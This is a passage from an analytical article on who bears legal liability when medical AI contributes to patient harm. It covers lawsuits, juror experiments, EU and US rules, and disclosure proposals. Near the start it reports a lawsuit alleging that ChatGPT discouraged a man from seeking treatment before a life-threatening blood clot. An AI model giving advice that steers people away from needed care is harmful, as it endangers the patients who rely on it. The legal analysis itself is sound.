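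NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in a patient's injury. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol for both developments. The claims and referrals are only accusations so far, and an opinion article is a weak source for them.

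CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in July, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he developed a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* adds that he accuses the company of negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine, in what is reportedly the first suit of its kind. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the chatbot is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. No clinician saw the advice, so the court may have to decide what a developer owes the people its software advises.

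Some courts have not addressed the machine's role. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) describes a man who died after robot-assisted surgery for rectal cancer in 2023. The court held the hospital 50% liable because staff had underestimated how ill he was and monitored him inadequately. Zhang objects that the judgment never examined whether the robot contributed to the complication. That may be a fair criticism of the reasoning, but the failures in aftercare were enough to show fault.

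California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault, so the law does not make claims about autonomous software much easier to prove.

### Would jurors blame a doctor for following AI?

Lay jurors decide many US malpractice trials, and their expected verdicts influence the much larger number of settlements. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might judge the scenarios in Price and colleagues' analysis. Its participants, a representative sample of US adults recruited in March 2020, each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy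 drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg), and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, rather than giving verdicts. A higher score means less blame. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with US adults and extended it to Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

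| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German physicians, 2023–24 (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

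In 2020, jurors blamed a doctor who followed non-standard AI advice slightly less than one who rejected it, and the later samples showed no significant difference. If jurors cared only about standard care, they would have blamed the doctor who followed the advice more. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people weigh both the standard of care and the AI's advice. Both factors favour a doctor who accepts the AI's recommendation of standard care over one who rejects it.

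The later study supports this pattern for laypeople, but the effect is smaller. Among US adults, the gap between following and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The question's wording had changed slightly, which may explain some of the drop. The original study excluded a third of the people who completed it, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including them did not change the conclusion.

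Tacconelli and colleagues think the same explanation fits the German physicians. Their data support it only weakly, because the physicians' ratings depended on whether the doctor had followed the AI, but not significantly on whether the treatment was standard. With only 248 physicians, the study could have missed a modest effect of standard care.

### A missed finding that the software had flagged

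Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked for verdicts. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and about one who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, which varied whether the radiologist used AI, what it found and whether participants learned its error rate. These are the results that the university gives for the brain bleed:

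| What participants were told | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| AI also found no bleed, with the share of its negative results that are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Software that disagreed with the radiologist hurt her defence by almost 20 percentage points, while software that made the same mistake helped it by only about six points unless jurors knew the software's error rate. Bernstein suggests that people assume AI is always right until they see evidence that it isn't. Telling jurors the error rate could therefore make their verdicts better informed, provided the rate was measured in patients like the one in the case.

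A follow-up in March 2026 tested whether the order of work matters. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read that the radiologist had missed the bleed even though AI had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after. The harm and the final error were the same in both cases, so participants apparently gave her credit for the extra effort or for the independent first opinion.

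Reading every scan twice would use up much of the time AI is supposed to save. Radiologists might instead protect themselves by agreeing with the software. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that this would cause patients unnecessary tests and worry. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists often decided against recalling a woman whom the software had marked as highest risk. If such a woman later turns out to have had cancer, the record will show that a radiologist disregarded a warning. Radiologists who fear such a record could recall more healthy women.

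Tobia and colleagues regard their result as good news because it suggests that malpractice law will not stop doctors from using AI. The experiments on automation bias make it less reassuring, because a legal penalty for disagreeing with AI would give doctors another reason to accept wrong recommendations.

All these participants judged short written cases. They did not hear opposing experts or discuss a verdict with other jurors, and either could change the result. A doctor made the final decision in every experiment, so the results do not show how jurors would treat a device that decided alone.

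### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human supervisor of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash. A supervisor can absorb the blame for an accident, even one they had little control over, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. She argues that accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes and paid too little attention to the design of the systems they operated.

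Some doctors expect to be held responsible when AI contributes to harm. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault, because the doctor is "supposed to be overseeing it". Radiologists are more divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

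Whether such blame is unfair depends on what the clinician could have done. The optometrist saw the spots, knew what they might mean and had the authority to refer the patient. The family doctor could not interpret the photographs, so requiring her signature would make her responsible without making the test safer. A radiologist who has ten seconds per scan falls somewhere between these two cases. Her employer set the pace and ought to share responsibility for what she misses.

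There are also good reasons to keep a named professional responsible. Someone who may have to answer for a mistake has a reason to look carefully, and the patient has a person to question. A clinician can examine the patient and notice what the software never measured. The clinician also has duties of confidentiality and informed consent, which a developer with no direct relationship to the patient may not share. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024), European lawmakers first restricted automated decisions partly to stop human decision-makers from shifting their responsibility onto machines.

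The two positions are compatible if each party is responsible for what it controls. A named clinician can be responsible for examining the patient, checking that the software is suitable for that patient and acting on its result, while the developer is responsible for errors that no competent clinician could have detected. Utah's agreement with Doctronic shields a prescriber who only lent her name to a renewal. This spares her unfair blame, but it also means that her name gives the patient little protection.

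### Hospitals, insurers and compensation funds

Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. AI performs differently from place to place, and a hospital is often the only party able to adapt and monitor it locally. But a hospital can do so only if it knows how the software works, so they would shift liability to the developer if the developer keeps that information secret.

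This gives the duty to the party best able to prevent harm, and the patient would not have to identify which employee made the mistake. It might do little for the man whose retinopathy the software missed, because the proposal covers only negligent injuries. A small practice could also find the monitoring hard to afford.

A hospital that takes on a larger share of liability when it adopts AI may still pay for fewer injuries. Suppose a hospital has 150 injuries a year and pays for a third of them, or 50. If adopting AI made it responsible for two-thirds of all injuries, it would pay for fewer than before if the total fell below 75. If AI prevented 40% of the injuries, 90 would remain and the hospital would pay for 60. It might then reject software that would have spared 60 patients an injury.

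Insurance can spread these costs. An insurer that has to pay for a product's errors also has a reason to check how accurate the product is, so clinics could treat a refusal to cover it as a warning. But insurers need claims data to set a fair price, and there have been few claims involving AI so far. If the premium does not depend on how well a product performs, insurance may weaken the incentive to improve it.

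Some reformers would go further and compensate patients without requiring proof of fault. New Zealand does this for many treatment injuries through a public scheme, and in return largely bars patients from suing for compensation. Developers or hospitals could finance a similar fund for clinical AI by paying a small fee for each use. Such a fund would suit errors that are rare, expected and hard to trace to anyone's carelessness.

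But such a fund would still have to separate harm caused by the software's error from harm caused by the disease. It would also have to decide which missed diagnoses qualify, since no test detects every case. If all developers paid the same fee, the makers of accurate software would subsidise the makers of less accurate software. A fee based on each product's record would be fairer, although the record would often omit missed diagnoses because nobody discovers them.

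### European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates safety to prevent injuries but does not provide compensation for injured patients. Under the Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The developer must design the AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. A hospital must assign this oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out.

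The Act still allows autonomous devices, because the oversight it requires depends on the risk and the degree of autonomy. A closed-loop insulin pump could probably comply without anyone approving each dose, as long as the user can understand its warnings and take over.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from National Law Review, gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. The existing device rules apply in the meantime.

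Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The conditions for allowing such decisions are stricter when they use health data. The patient generally has to consent explicitly, or a law must allow the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, and there must be suitable safeguards. Where the decision relies on consent, the patient can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

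In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give any system with a human in it. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The bank made the final choice, but it almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Regulators also require human involvement to be meaningful, so the person must be competent and able to change the outcome.

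Van Kolfschooten argues that the ruling could extend Article 22 to some medical software that only advises. A doctor who almost always accepts the output, perhaps because of automation bias, may add too little to count as a decision-maker. Whether Article 22 applies would depend on the facts of each case. The clinical officers in Kenya ignored about a quarter of AI Consult's red alerts, which makes it hard to argue that the software decided for them. Software that clears X-rays without a human reader is a much clearer case for Article 22.

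The right to human intervention may give patients little protection if the clinician cannot tell when the software is wrong. Van Kolfschooten also points out that GDPR consent does not guarantee an alternative without AI. A patient whose clinic has no eye specialist might have to choose between the software and no examination.

The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient seeking compensation therefore has to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The developer also remains liable for defects introduced by updates it controls.

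In the optometrist's case, the directive removes much of the advantage that developers of advisory software have had in US courts. If a defect and a clinician's mistake together caused the injury, the patient can still recover in full from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from the clinician. The man at the second clinic would also have a stronger claim than in the United States, but he would still have to prove that the software was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A product that misses the share of cases stated on its label may meet that expectation. Claims against doctors and hospitals remain mostly a matter of national law, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI.

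### Informing patients

A patient who does not know that AI is involved cannot refuse it or ask for a human opinion. Van Kolfschooten finds it unclear whether European patients' rights require doctors to disclose AI at every step. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but not for decisions made with medical devices. In California, Assembly Bill 3030 requires providers to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them.

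Chinese law already requires doctors to explain a patient's condition and treatment, and to obtain explicit consent for surgery and for special examinations and treatments. Zhang proposes to extend this duty according to the role the AI plays, and to allocate liability on the same scale:

| Role of the AI | What the doctor must tell the patient | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as transcription software | At most, that it is part of the routine | The doctor |
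| Adviser, such as software that assesses stroke scans | That AI took part, and why the doctor accepted or rejected its advice | The doctor for the decision, the developer for defects in the algorithm |
| Collaborator, such as an intensive-care system that proposes treatment | How doctor and software reach a decision together, and how uncertain it is | Largely the patient, after an adequate explanation |
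| Autonomous system, such as some surgical robots | What the system will decide alone, so that the patient can specifically authorise it | The developer if the system exceeds the authorisation, otherwise mainly the patient |

Matching the explanation given to patients to the AI's role makes sense. Patients gain little from hearing about transcription software, but they would want to know if a machine will perform surgery or prescribe without approval. Recording why a doctor rejected the software's advice would also help her answer an accusation that she ignored it.

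Zhang's allocation of liability is harder to defend. Zhang writes that the developer of an autonomous system assumes primary responsibility, but the detailed rule applies this only when the system exceeds what the patient authorised. Missing a case of retinopathy is an error within the authorised task, so the man at the second clinic would bear most of the loss himself, although he had no way to check the result. Consent normally covers the known risks of competent care and does not excuse a defective product. Zhang would leave the developer liable in proportion to its fault, but the man would have to prove a fault in an algorithm he cannot inspect.
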